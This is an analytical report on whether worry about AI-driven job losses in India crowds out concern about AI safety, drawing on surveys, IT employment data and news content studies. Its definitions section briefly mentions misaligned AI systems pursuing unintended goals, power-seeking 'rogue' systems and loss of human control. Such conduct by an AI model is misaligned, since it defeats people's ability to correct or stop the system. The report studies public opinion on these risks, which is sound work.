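# Does worry about job losses displace concern about AI safety and catastrophic risk in India?

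## The claim, the kinds of AI concern, and the Indian setting

Nearly six million people in India work in information technology (IT). Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of their work well, such as writing and testing software or running other companies' payrolls, so Indian discussion of AI often turns to employment. Some observers argue that this worry about jobs leads Indians to pay too little attention to criminal use of AI, systems that act against their makers' wishes, and the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe. Their argument has four premises.

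1. Job loss dominates Indian talk about AI.
2. Attention to one danger lowers attention to another.
3. Concern about AI safety in India is lower as a result.
4. This ordering of dangers is a mistake.

### What would count as evidence

Whether job loss dominates depends on its prominence, meaning the share of survey answers, articles or policy text it receives compared with other concerns. Open-ended survey questions, which let people name their own worries, and counts of news stories both measure prominence well. Prompted questions, which ask whether people share a named worry, measure it badly because many people will agree to a worry they would never have raised. Single examples can't establish prominence, since the same person can be cited for either concern. The Wire's *Job Crisis or Sustainable Growth* cites a warning of "massive unemployment" from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate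 often called the godfather of AI, while The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* describes him as a scientist who considers AI an existential threat.

Economic talk about AI also covers more than layoffs. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) name economic growth, inclusive development and competitiveness as the primary goal "at this stage", and describe new jobs as an expected result of wide AI adoption. This is growth framing, which presents AI mainly as a source of income, productivity and national advancement. A speech can be entirely about the economy without using job-loss framing, which presents AI mainly as a threat to employment, wages or entry-level careers.

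The premise about attention is causal, since crowding out means that attention to one concern reduces attention to another. A poll in which many people name jobs and few name catastrophe cannot show this, because the results would be the same if most people had never heard the case for worrying about catastrophe. Researchers can test for crowding out by giving a random half of their subjects an article about layoffs, then asking everyone about other dangers. The effect might also run the opposite way, with attention to one concern raising attention to another, which is called complementarity. For example, someone who starts reading about AI after a cousin loses a job may go on to read about deepfakes and rogue systems.

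If surveys find low concern about AI safety in India, that alone would not show that worry about jobs caused it. Stronger evidence would be, for instance, that Indians who worry most about work worry less about catastrophe than similar people do, or that concern about catastrophe fell as layoffs rose. Other explanations are possible. Before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) attributed the low place of catastrophic risk on most developing countries' agendas to a greater worry about access to the technology. Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*, an essay from the same month, argues more broadly that global elites stopped discussing very powerful AI at some point in 2024. If that is right, silence on the subject in Delhi needs no explanation specific to India.

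No survey could establish that the ordering is a mistake, because that depends on how likely and how large each danger is, and on what India could do about it.

### The kinds of concern

Employment concern is worry that people will lose work, pay or a start in a career because of AI. An Indian example is the decision by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT services company, to lay off nearly 20,000 people in 2025.

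Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example through deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. The Indian guidelines use deepfakes as their example of malicious use.

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. No Indian incident of misalignment is as well known as the TCS layoffs, though Indian specialists discuss the problem. Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* summarises an event on AI safety in India, where one speaker described the problem as getting a system to behave as users expect when a literal reading of their request would do harm.

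Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. A company that can switch off its misaligned chatbot has not lost control of it. The Indian examples of this concern also come from documents rather than actual incidents. Researchers at the same event presented ASTRA, a database of AI hazards in India, which separates "social" risks, such as linguistic bias, from "frontier" risks, such as systems that seek power or go rogue. The government's guidelines include the principle that humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems.

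Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse, and existential risk is the extreme case of extinction or permanent ruin. India formally acknowledged the possibility of catastrophe as one of the 28 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2025). Some Indian writers go further. The India Forum essay calls "superintelligent" AI, more capable than the best human minds at every mental task, the biggest threat of all. The foreword to *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian security think tank NatStrat, cites an international call to ban the development of such systems until scientists agree that it can be safe.

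These categories overlap because misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, while "catastrophic" describes its size. If a fraudster uses a deepfake of a man on a video call to persuade his mother to send 40,000 rupees, that is misuse but not a catastrophe. A poll that found great fear of deepfakes in India would therefore show strong concern about one part of AI safety, but it would not measure fear of mass death.

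Sudden mass unemployment is a harder case, because it might itself count as a catastrophe. In 2026 Scroll, an Indian news site, used The Economist's phrase "AI jobs apocalypse" as a warning especially relevant to India. Down To Earth's *India’s challenging AI predicament* cites a forecast that AI automation could threaten over 60% of India's formal-sector jobs by 2030. But nearly 90% of Indian employment is informal, according to Deccan Herald's *When India's AI turn meets labour realities*. Together, these figures imply that the threatened formal-sector jobs make up roughly 6% of all Indian jobs, and not all of them would necessarily be lost.

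The damage from layoffs could spread, however. Rajagopalan (2024) points out that before the pandemic the top fifth of Indian earners accounted for 45% of income and 36% of consumption, and that urban workers suffered severely when those households cut their spending during the lockdowns. Mass layoffs at large firms could have the same effect. Unemployment would meet the definition of a catastrophe if it led to lasting social collapse, but layoffs in the tens of thousands fall far short of that. A respondent who tells a pollster "mass unemployment" may mean either, so how researchers code such answers can affect whether Indians appear to worry about catastrophe at all.

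Some Indian specialists reject the division between jobs and safety. Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the committee behind the guidelines, says in the interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) that he considers job displacement part of the safety conversation, because it is unsafe to hand most of a job to AI before it is fit to act alone. *AI and the Future of Work in India*, from CeRAI, the centre for responsible AI that Ravindran founded in Chennai, proposes that India's AI Safety Institute also oversee the technology's effects on labour. If safety is defined this way, worry about jobs cannot compete with worry about safety, because it is part of it. But an institute that takes on the labour market may still have fewer staff left to study rogue systems.

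### Why employment weighs so heavily

Indian IT services companies grew by doing foreign clients' software and office work with staff who cost less than the clients' own. Founding Fuel's *India Is Asking the Wrong Question About AI* explains that this "labour arbitrage" was profitable because capable workers were scarce and clients found it costly to switch supplier. Revenue has risen roughly in step with headcount. AI weakens that link because when each engineer can do more, the supply of coding and testing grows faster than demand and clients push for lower prices.

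AI is already affecting the finances of Indian IT companies. Analysts at the bank Nomura expect AI-led price cuts to reduce these companies' revenue by 3–4% in fiscal 2027 (the year to March 2027), though they think the pressure could begin to ease within two to three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). In IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026), Anuj Sethi of the rating agency Crisil says clients are reopening existing contracts.

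The number of IT jobs does not by itself explain the anxiety. The industry's six million workers are only about 1% of India's workforce, according to The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). In fiscal 2026, a decent year, the industry added a net 135,000 jobs. That is less than 2% of the about 8 million new jobs India needs each year, by the estimate in Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India*.

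A salaried job with a software company is rare and prized in India, where nine workers in ten have informal employment. Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs* (2026) calls the sector the engine of middle-class aspiration. Entry-level coding, testing and customer support have employed graduates from a fast-growing higher education system. The Deccan Herald article describes the immediate danger as "compression", in which the bottom layer of formal employment shrinks before enough better work appears above it. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) says the old promise of "study well, get a job" no longer holds for young Indians. It blames a global slowdown and over-hiring after the pandemic as well as AI.

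Graduates were struggling to find work before the present round of job cuts. Rajagopalan's 2024 essay linked fear of AI to youth unemployment of over 40%, although estimates of that rate vary widely by age group and survey. IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026), citing data from the job site foundit, reports that one in four entry-level IT jobs, where graduates usually start, disappeared in the year to August 2026, and that the IT industry's share of all new-graduate hiring fell from 32% to 24%. Active technology openings had fallen to a 28-month low by June, according to Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026). Experienced staff have lost work too. The American software company Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India in March 2026. Outlook India reported that one of them, a 52-year-old with 14 years at the firm, was applying to at least five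 companies a day.

The industry as a whole has still grown so far. Nasscom, its trade association, estimated in *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that revenue rose 6.1% to $315 billion in fiscal 2026 and headcount rose 2.3%. Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26* gives the headcount as 5.95 million, up from 5.82 million. The five largest IT services companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The rating agency Brickwork expects revenue to grow 6% again in fiscal 2027, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026).

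The hiring figures look better than they are, because TCS's layoffs depressed the 2025 number and make the rise since then look steep. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that the five companies were on course for their lowest yearly net hiring in a decade. Data from the staffing firm Xpheno, which the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in October, show a 3% fall in headcount in 2026. This count and the five-company one may cover different firms and kinds of staff. In November 2026 Nasscom itself asked the government for a three-year scheme to help IT firms adapt to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026).

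Some technology work has moved outside the IT industry. In the foundit data, demand for technology occupations rose 10% over the year while hiring by the IT industry fell 6%, because banks, manufacturers, hospitals and the Indian offices of multinationals now recruit their own technologists. This does little to help new graduates, since across the whole job market hiring grew only for candidates with seven to ten years' experience. There is therefore good evidence for the fear that new graduates will be shut out, but not, for now, for the fear that the industry is collapsing.

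### The older charge of distraction

The familiar complaint about attention to AI risk is that talk of extinction distracts from everyday harm, the reverse of the claim examined here. In India, that complaint goes back at least to Reddy (2017), then an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, who wrote that AI would not "go rogue" in the near future and that talk of a theoretical existential risk must not blind policymakers to the very real issues.

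The complaint became prominent worldwide in 2023, after the success of chatbots put existential risk on governments' agendas. Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also suspected that such talk had a motive, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe how the dispute hardened into two camps, "AI Ethics" for present harms and "AI Safety" for future ones. They call the conflict between them apparent.

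Indian versions of this claim have continued to appear. The Policy Circle article argues that the attention now going to "speculative and existential" threats should go to immediate ones, including job losses. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) objects to the dominance of a "speculative existential risk narrative" in AI safety. Ravindran called "existential risk" one of the two most overused terms in the field.

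The claim about India and jobs reverses this complaint, with worry about present harm displacing worry about future harm. Both versions assume that people have a fixed amount of attention. The philosopher Huw Price disputes that in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), a reply to the Nature editorial. He asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since sensible regulation has to deal with both. He concedes that time and money are limited, but his main argument is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This supports spending some of both on catastrophic risk even in a country with urgent problems, but it leaves open whether worry about jobs is what keeps catastrophic risk out of Indian debate.

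Experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since found little sign that existential warnings distract people from present harms. That result counts against the older complaint more than against the claim that worry about job losses displaces concern about catastrophic risk in India. Losing a salary could still easily take people's minds off extinction.

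## What surveys show about Indians' worries over AI

Job loss is one of Indians' main worries about AI, but surveys do not show that it dominates the others. In a 2026 national survey, fewer than a third of Indian adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a much smaller share than in most rich countries. Some groups of Indian technology workers are far more anxious about layoffs. Surveys of consumers and professionals also find concern about fake content, data security and the loss of human judgement. There are hardly any figures on how many Indians fear an AI catastrophe, so surveys cannot show that this fear is unusually low in India or that worry about jobs keeps it low.

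### What a national sample expects

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a 37-country survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center, which asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in people's own country over the next 20 years. In India, 29% expected fewer jobs, 21% expected more, 12% expected little difference and 35% were unsure, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* (2026). The median across all the countries was 46% for fewer jobs and 9% for more.

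Uncertainty explains part of the gap, since 39% of Indians told Pew they had heard or read nothing about AI. But a gap remains among people who gave a definite answer, with about 47% of Indians in that group expecting fewer jobs, compared with 83% of Americans. The US figure is calculated from a separate Pew Research Center survey in June 2026, in which 71% of adults expected fewer jobs, 10% expected little difference and 5% expected more.

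Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* reports that the spring 2026 interviews in India were face to face, so the sample could include people who never go online. This makes the survey the best guide to the country as a whole. Among Indians aged 18 to 34, 33% expected fewer jobs, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. That fits the fear that AI will shut new graduates out of work, though about two-thirds of the younger group did not expect fewer jobs. Indians were also slightly less likely than people elsewhere to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (23%, against a median of 28%).

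Pew's question is a limited test of whether job loss dominates. It mentions jobs, so it cannot show whether people would have raised them unprompted, and it asks what people expect rather than what worries them. Expecting job losses evidently does not make a population anxious about AI in general. In South Korea, about seven in ten people or more expected AI to reduce jobs in the 2026 survey, yet a year earlier only 16% had said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That was the lowest share among the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). India's share was 19%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), compared with half in the United States.

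### What people raise without a prompt

The largest set of open-ended answers comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by Claude. 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, about 5,000 of them in South Asia. Claude first asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and one person could be counted in more than one.

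Unreliability was the most common concern worldwide, with 26.7% of people worried about false or unverifiable answers. Jobs and the economy worried 22.3%, and losing human autonomy 21.9%. Misinformation was a concern for 13.6%, and malicious use, which ranges from scams to bioweapons, for 13.0%. Existential risk came last of the 13 main concerns, at 6.7%.

In South Asia, 21.5% of interviewees raised jobs and the economy as a concern, slightly below the worldwide share. But 17% of South Asian interviewees had no concerns, compared with about 11% of all interviewees and 8% of North Americans. Among those who named at least one concern, about 26% of South Asians mentioned jobs, similar to the shares for the whole group (25%) and North Americans (27%).

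The regional figures give some support to the idea that Indians are especially anxious about work. The share concerned about work was higher in South Asia (21.5%) than in Southeast Asia (19.3%), Latin America (18.5%), sub-Saharan Africa (18.2%) or Central Asia (15.9%), and was closer to the levels in East Asia and Europe. However, Anthropic's report does not separate India from the rest of South Asia.

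The report also gives no existential-risk figure for South Asia or India. It says that overall concern tends to be lower in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America, and that people there tend to worry more about unreliability and jobs than about "more abstract concerns" such as governance, misinformation and existential risk. The South Asian share is therefore probably below 6.7%. If so, South Asian users raised jobs at least three times as often as existential risk. Users worldwide also raised jobs more than three times as often, so this pattern is not unique to India.

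Anthropic's categories affect the comparison. "Existential risk" included AI that is uncontrollable or misaligned, which covers more than extinction, while fear of an engineered pandemic that kills millions would count under malicious use. The share of people who fear some catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than 6.7%. Misuse is also split between two categories, malicious use and misinformation. Between 13.6% and 26.6% of people raised at least one of them, depending on how many raised both. At the top of that range, misuse overall would be a more common worry than jobs.

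Claude users who chose to spend time talking about the product are not typical of any country, least of all India, where many people have never heard of AI. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because the most common wish was for help with work, and people who have just described their jobs may be more likely to mention losing them. If software engineers were overrepresented among Indian users, that would probably distort the jobs figure less than one might expect, since Anthropic found that worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across occupations.

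Regional differences also give some reason to doubt that job fears push other fears about AI aside. North America and Oceania had the highest shares of people worried about jobs, and people there were also more likely than average to worry about weak governance of AI (18% and 19%, against 15% worldwide). Both worries were less common in most poorer regions. If worrying about jobs reduced attention to other dangers, regions with more of one worry would tend to have less of the other. Regional averages can hide trade-offs within individuals, but these averages fit a simpler explanation, that some populations worry more about AI in general.

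### Consumers, employees and technology workers

Commercial surveys find plenty of unease about AI in India but seldom establish its cause. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous. The share of Indians who said yes had risen 14 percentage points in a year, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Apeejay News puts the 2025 figures for India at 66% nervous and 65% excited. Respondents might have been nervous about layoffs, deepfakes or bad medical advice from a chatbot, so the increase is not evidence of growing fear for jobs.

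For the next edition, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 Indians online, all from the most affluent class in the system that Indian market researchers use to grade households. Nearly 80% were excited and 63% were anxious. Ipsos says that worries about automation and job displacement dominate discussion in some markets, but that Indians online tend to focus on the opportunities. It lists privacy, ethics, misinformation and environmental impact as the issues that still concern them, and does not mention employment. The report gives no percentages for these concerns, so the list is the pollster's interpretation rather than a measured ranking. The respondents were also among the Indians best placed to gain from AI.

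*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found widespread concern about AI misuse in India. Among Indian respondents, 64% were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections, 71% were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have produced it, and 87% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. The harm they most often reported experiencing was a loss of human contact, at 60%. The Indian summary has no figure for fear of unemployment to compare with these, but it shows that many Indians express concern about at least one part of AI safety when asked.

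Surveys of Indian workers show both optimism about AI and an expectation of job cuts. In a 2026 survey by the recruitment firm Michael Page, some 88% of Indian professionals expected AI to improve productivity and 97% were willing to develop their AI skills, according to Business Today's *Indians want AI at work* (2026). They also had concerns about human judgement and data security. In a survey by Blind, an anonymous discussion app for employees, 66% of India's AI and machine-learning workers expected job cuts within three to six months, as Business Today's *AI layoffs in India* (2026) reports. Engineers were the least worried group, even though software development is one of the fields AI is changing most.

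The Blind figure is more than twice the share of Indian adults who told Pew that AI would reduce jobs over 20 years. Both figures can be accurate because the surveys cover different groups. Blind's machine-learning specialists follow layoffs closely and are a tiny part of the workforce, while Pew's sample represents the whole adult population. Relying on the Blind survey alone would give the impression of a country in fear for its jobs, whereas Pew's results suggest that it is largely undecided.

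In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report a 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The most common fears about AI included job displacement, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". India had one of the highest net shares expecting AI to make society better, behind Nigeria and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson do not break down the individual fears by country, so it is unclear whether Indians shared the concern about control.

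The table sets the main surveys side by side. A blank cell means that the source gives no such figure.

| Survey and source | Date | Sample and mode | Question | Jobs | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Business Standard | Feb–May 2026 | National sample of Indian adults, face to face | Will AI mean more or fewer jobs in your country over 20 years? | 29% fewer, 21% more | |
| Anthropic | Dec 2025 | About 5,000 Claude users in South Asia, online | Open-ended: could AI develop against your vision or values? | 21.5% raised jobs or the economy | 6.7% worldwide |
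| Public First, in Zhang and Johnson | 2026 | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India | Top concerns for the next five years, and fears about AI | Among the most common fears across the 15 countries | Loss of control also among the most common |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, in Apeejay News | Mar–Apr 2025 | Indian part of a 30-country survey | Do AI products make you nervous? Excited? | | |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, in Ipsos | 2026 | 1,000 affluent Indians, online | Anxiety and excitement about AI | | |
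| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 2025 | Indian part of a 47-country survey, online | Concern about negative outcomes of AI | | |
| Blind, in Business Today | Published Aug 2026 | AI and machine-learning workers in India | Do you expect job cuts within 3–6 months? | 66% yes | |

### How the wording changes the answer

The surveys disagree partly because they asked the question differently. Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so a person could agree with both. In 2025 the two Indian shares added up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents said they were both nervous and excited. In 2026 the overlap was at least 43%. Pew instead asked people which feeling was stronger, and only 19% of Indians chose concern. Someone who is nervous about AI but more excited by it would count as worried in the Ipsos survey but not in Pew's.

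The Melbourne and KPMG study found an even wider gap within a single sample. While 78% of its Indian respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, only 22% believed that the risks outweighed the benefits. Similarly, 87% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation, but just 48% said AI needed regulation. Respondents can agree that a named danger is worrying without having to choose between it and something else, as they must when asked to weigh the two.

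People also answer differently about their own jobs than about the country. Voronoi's chart *Will AI Replace Jobs?* shows that, of 21 countries, India, Pakistan and Indonesia had the highest shares of people expecting to lose their own job to a computer or machine within ten years. The share across all the countries was 54%. The data probably come from a University of Toronto survey that covered the same number of countries and is described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*.

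This seems to contradict both Pew and Anthropic, which found more concern about jobs in richer countries. Several differences between the surveys could explain this. A "computer or machine" includes factory robots and ticket machines as well as AI, so a textile worker in Tamil Nadu might answer yes without having heard of chatbots. People who expect a machine to take over their present job may also expect to find another, especially in a fast-growing economy. And if the respondents answered online, the Indian sample would have contained too many educated city dwellers with office jobs and too few farm labourers.

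Survey questions with shorter deadlines and narrower wording produce lower numbers. The 2025 Ipsos survey asked specifically about AI and the next five years. Worldwide, 11% of people thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job in that time, and about a quarter thought it somewhat likely. The combined share is about 17 points below the 54% in the chart, although the two surveys covered different countries.

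People can also expect to be replaced without worrying about it. Pakistan was in the top three on Voronoi's chart, but in another global survey only 13% of Pakistanis were worried about AI replacing their work, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. That survey also found that more people worldwide were unconcerned about being replaced than were afraid of it. Anyone citing the chart as proof that Indians are unusually afraid for their jobs would need to explain why Pakistan ranks so high on it when so few Pakistanis said they were worried when asked directly.

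Age patterns in worry about AI and jobs differ between countries. S&P Global (2026) asked people whether AI could someday eliminate their own job. In China, 55% of those aged 55 and over agreed strongly or somewhat, compared with 35% of older Americans. Only 9% of Chinese aged 18 to 24 agreed strongly. In India, Pew found that young people were more likely to expect job losses, though its question was about the whole country, not respondents' own jobs. The idea that young people starting their careers are naturally more anxious about AI would fit India better than China.

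Anthropic suggests two reasons why users in poorer regions worry less about work. AI has spread less widely there, so losing a job to it may feel abstract compared with more immediate economic pressures, and people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead. Pew's results fit the second explanation, since 21% of Indians expected AI to bring more jobs, over twice the median. But South Asian Claude users raised jobs only three percentage points less often than North American users did, while the Pew figures for India and the United States are 42 points apart. The gap is probably smaller among Claude users because they are similar to each other across countries.

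### A claim that does not match its chart

The AI Index lists India among the countries where over 60% of people expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, along with Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. This would be strong evidence that Indians see AI as a source of work if the text were reliable, but the chart meant to support it shows something else. It shows how many people prioritize advancing science, medicine and other fields, and how many prioritize protecting industries through regulation.

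The chart uses a poll that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google in September and October 2025, with about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries. The jobs claim may come from a different question in the same poll, but it is still hard to reconcile with other evidence. A few months later, Pew found that about seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to reduce jobs, and a change of sample or wording would need a very large effect to turn that into a majority expecting a net gain. Pew also found that only 21% of Indians expected more jobs. A question that made everyone choose between creating and eliminating jobs could raise that number considerably, since a third of Indians in the Pew survey were unsure. But Google sells AI products and the sample was online, which are further reasons for caution, and the 60% figure should carry little weight while the text and chart disagree.

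### Online samples and the people they miss

Reports on Indian opinion can differ widely. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* calls Indians both the most aware of AI and the most fearful, while Pew finds them less aware than most and less likely to expect job losses. Online surveys miss people without internet access, who are also the least likely to have used AI. The AI Index warns that the online survey behind the Melbourne and KPMG study can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies.

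*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) presents the global results of that study. The researchers found that people in emerging economies view AI more positively, even after controlling for age and education. This answers the objection that India looks optimistic only because its online respondents are young graduates. It does not account for people missing from the sample. A statistical adjustment can give more weight to the few older or less educated respondents who answered online, but they may differ from people of the same age and schooling who have never owned a smartphone.

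The bias toward educated urban Indians could raise or lower the measured level of worry about job losses. This group is more exposed to layoffs in IT and has heard more about AI, and in around half of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard more were more likely to predict job losses. But they are also more likely to have benefited from AI, which could make them less worried. Adding rural and poorer Indians to a sample mainly adds people who are unsure, which lowers the share worried about jobs and probably the share worried about catastrophe too. Both shares would be lower because more respondents had no opinion, not because one concern had displaced the other.

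### How seldom Indians are asked about catastrophe

Of the surveys in the table, only Anthropic's and Public First's have published results on loss of control or existential risk, and those results combine India with other countries. The research literature has a similar gap. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, concentrates on North America and Europe, particularly the United States and Britain. It warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world and calls for similar reviews there.

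Catastrophic risk could look minor in India partly because pollsters have little interest in it. Companies that commission surveys of Indian consumers mostly want to know whether people will buy and use AI products, while recruitment firms and makers of workplace apps ask about work. Journalists who write up the results then have several figures on jobs and none on catastrophe, and readers may assume that few Indians worry about catastrophe.

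Pollsters' choice of questions cannot explain the whole pattern. Anthropic's interviewer did not suggest any particular danger to Claude users, and existential risk still ranked last among their main concerns. The report's description of poorer regions suggests that it was rarer still among South Asians. This is the best available evidence that few Indian AI users have catastrophe at the front of their minds, but it does not show that they would dismiss the danger if it were described to them. In the Public First poll, by contrast, fear of losing control was among the most common worries in the 15 countries combined.

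A better survey would ask a random half of its Indian sample an open-ended question about AI's dangers and give the other half a list that included job loss, fraud, loss of control and mass death. It would ask the second group which danger worried them most, so that they could not agree to all of them. If hardly anyone picked loss of control or mass death, concern about them really would be low. If many did, people's failure to mention them unprompted would have come from unfamiliarity with the idea. Interviewers would need to work face to face, use Indian languages and offer "not sure" as an answer.

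Asking the same people about both jobs and catastrophe would also let researchers look for signs that one worry crowds out the other, which national percentages cannot show. If 29% of people in a country fear for jobs and 5% fear catastrophe, all of that 5% might also fear for jobs, or none of them might.

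## How Indian news covers AI jobs and AI dangers

The published evidence is thin, but it does not show that Indian news coverage of AI is about little except layoffs. Such a focus could help explain why Indians so rarely mention catastrophe when they talk about AI, because people mostly learn about the danger of rogue AI from the news. In the most detailed study with separate figures for India, more articles covered misuse than economic harm. The study ends in October 2024, before the largest IT layoffs, so job stories may take a bigger share now. Even so, several Indian newspapers covered rogue AI agents in 2026, when worry about IT jobs was strong.

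### Measuring a frame's share

To measure prominence in news, researchers choose outlets and dates, then search for terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot". They discard irrelevant articles and code the rest by frame, the side of the subject an article emphasises. A report on the TCS layoffs would probably count as job-loss framing, and one on the income from a new data centre as growth framing. A frame's share is the percentage of coded articles that use it. One article can use several frames, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

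The number of search results for "AI jobs India" does not reliably measure Indian news coverage of AI and jobs, because it depends on what the search engine has indexed and can include many copies of the same news agency story.

Coding involves judgement, so two people usually code the same sample separately and compare their answers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) did this in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* with 1,060 one-sentence summaries of AI harms taken from news articles. Their agreement score was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then coded the remaining summaries, more than 46,000 of them. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, combined manual and automated coding to study both who speaks in the coverage and how the coverage frames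 AI.

Shares of coverage are easy to misread when the total is changing. In this invented example, an Indian newspaper triples its number of articles on AI risks in a year, and each article has only one frame.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 (40%) | 210 (70%) |
| Safety | 20 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Other risks | 40 (40%) | 60 (20%) |
| All articles on AI risks | 100 | 300 |

The number of safety articles rises by 50%, even though their share of the total halves. The share falls only because the number of job articles grows faster. If there were still 40 job articles in the second year, the 30 safety articles would make up 23% of the total, a larger share than in the first year.

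Coverage of job losses can crowd out coverage of AI safety even when the number of safety articles rises. The newspaper might have published 45 safety articles in the second year if its technology reporters had not been busy with layoffs. To detect crowding out, researchers need to estimate how many safety articles would have appeared without the layoff coverage, for example by comparing weeks with and without major layoffs.

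Coverage of AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which did not study India specifically, the increase was so large that almost any topic connected to AI received more coverage. The share of coverage about dangers and risks also grew.

### What the published counts show

Most content analyses of AI news deal with the United States and Europe, and few cover India. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares English-language online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and gives separate figures for India. It includes only articles that reported at least one harm or risk from AI. GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories and scored 0.90 out of 1 against the researchers' own coding of 300 harms.

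The Indian sample contains 1,255 articles from four websites. About three-quarters come from the Times of India (584) and the broadcaster NDTV (371). The table shows the percentage of articles that mention each category.

| Category of harm | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 34.6% | 31.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 28.9% | 37.4% |
| Misinformation | 16.4% | 19.5% |
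| Privacy and security | 15.9% | 14.4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15.5% | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8.2% | 9.2% |

Job loss falls under socioeconomic and environmental harm, along with inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation and pollution. That whole category made up about 29% of the Indian articles, so the share covering job loss was at most that and probably much smaller. Misuse was more common than socioeconomic and environmental harm in the Indian sample, whereas socioeconomic and environmental harm ranked first in the American sample. Misuse may have ranked higher in India because the period included the country's 2024 general election, which gave reporters reason to write about deepfakes and propaganda.

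The study has no separate figure for catastrophic risk. Its system safety category covers both AI that pursues its own goals and ordinary unreliability, such as a driverless car that fails in heavy rain, so the 14.8% for India could consist mostly of stories about faulty products. Terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon would count as misuse instead.

Like the regional survey results, these figures give little support to the idea that one concern displaces the other. India had a lower share of coverage than the United States for both economic harm and system safety, and the two shares show no clear relationship across the six countries. South Africa had the highest share for economic and environmental harm (44.7%) but also had more coverage of system safety (18.4%) than India. But Israel had the lowest share for economic harm and the highest for safety.

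India's safety share is low partly because Indian articles mentioned fewer harms, 2.6 on average compared with 3.0 in American articles, which lowers the Indian percentages in most categories. If each article counts once for every category it mentions, system safety makes up 11% of the Indian total and 13% of the American one, a much smaller gap.

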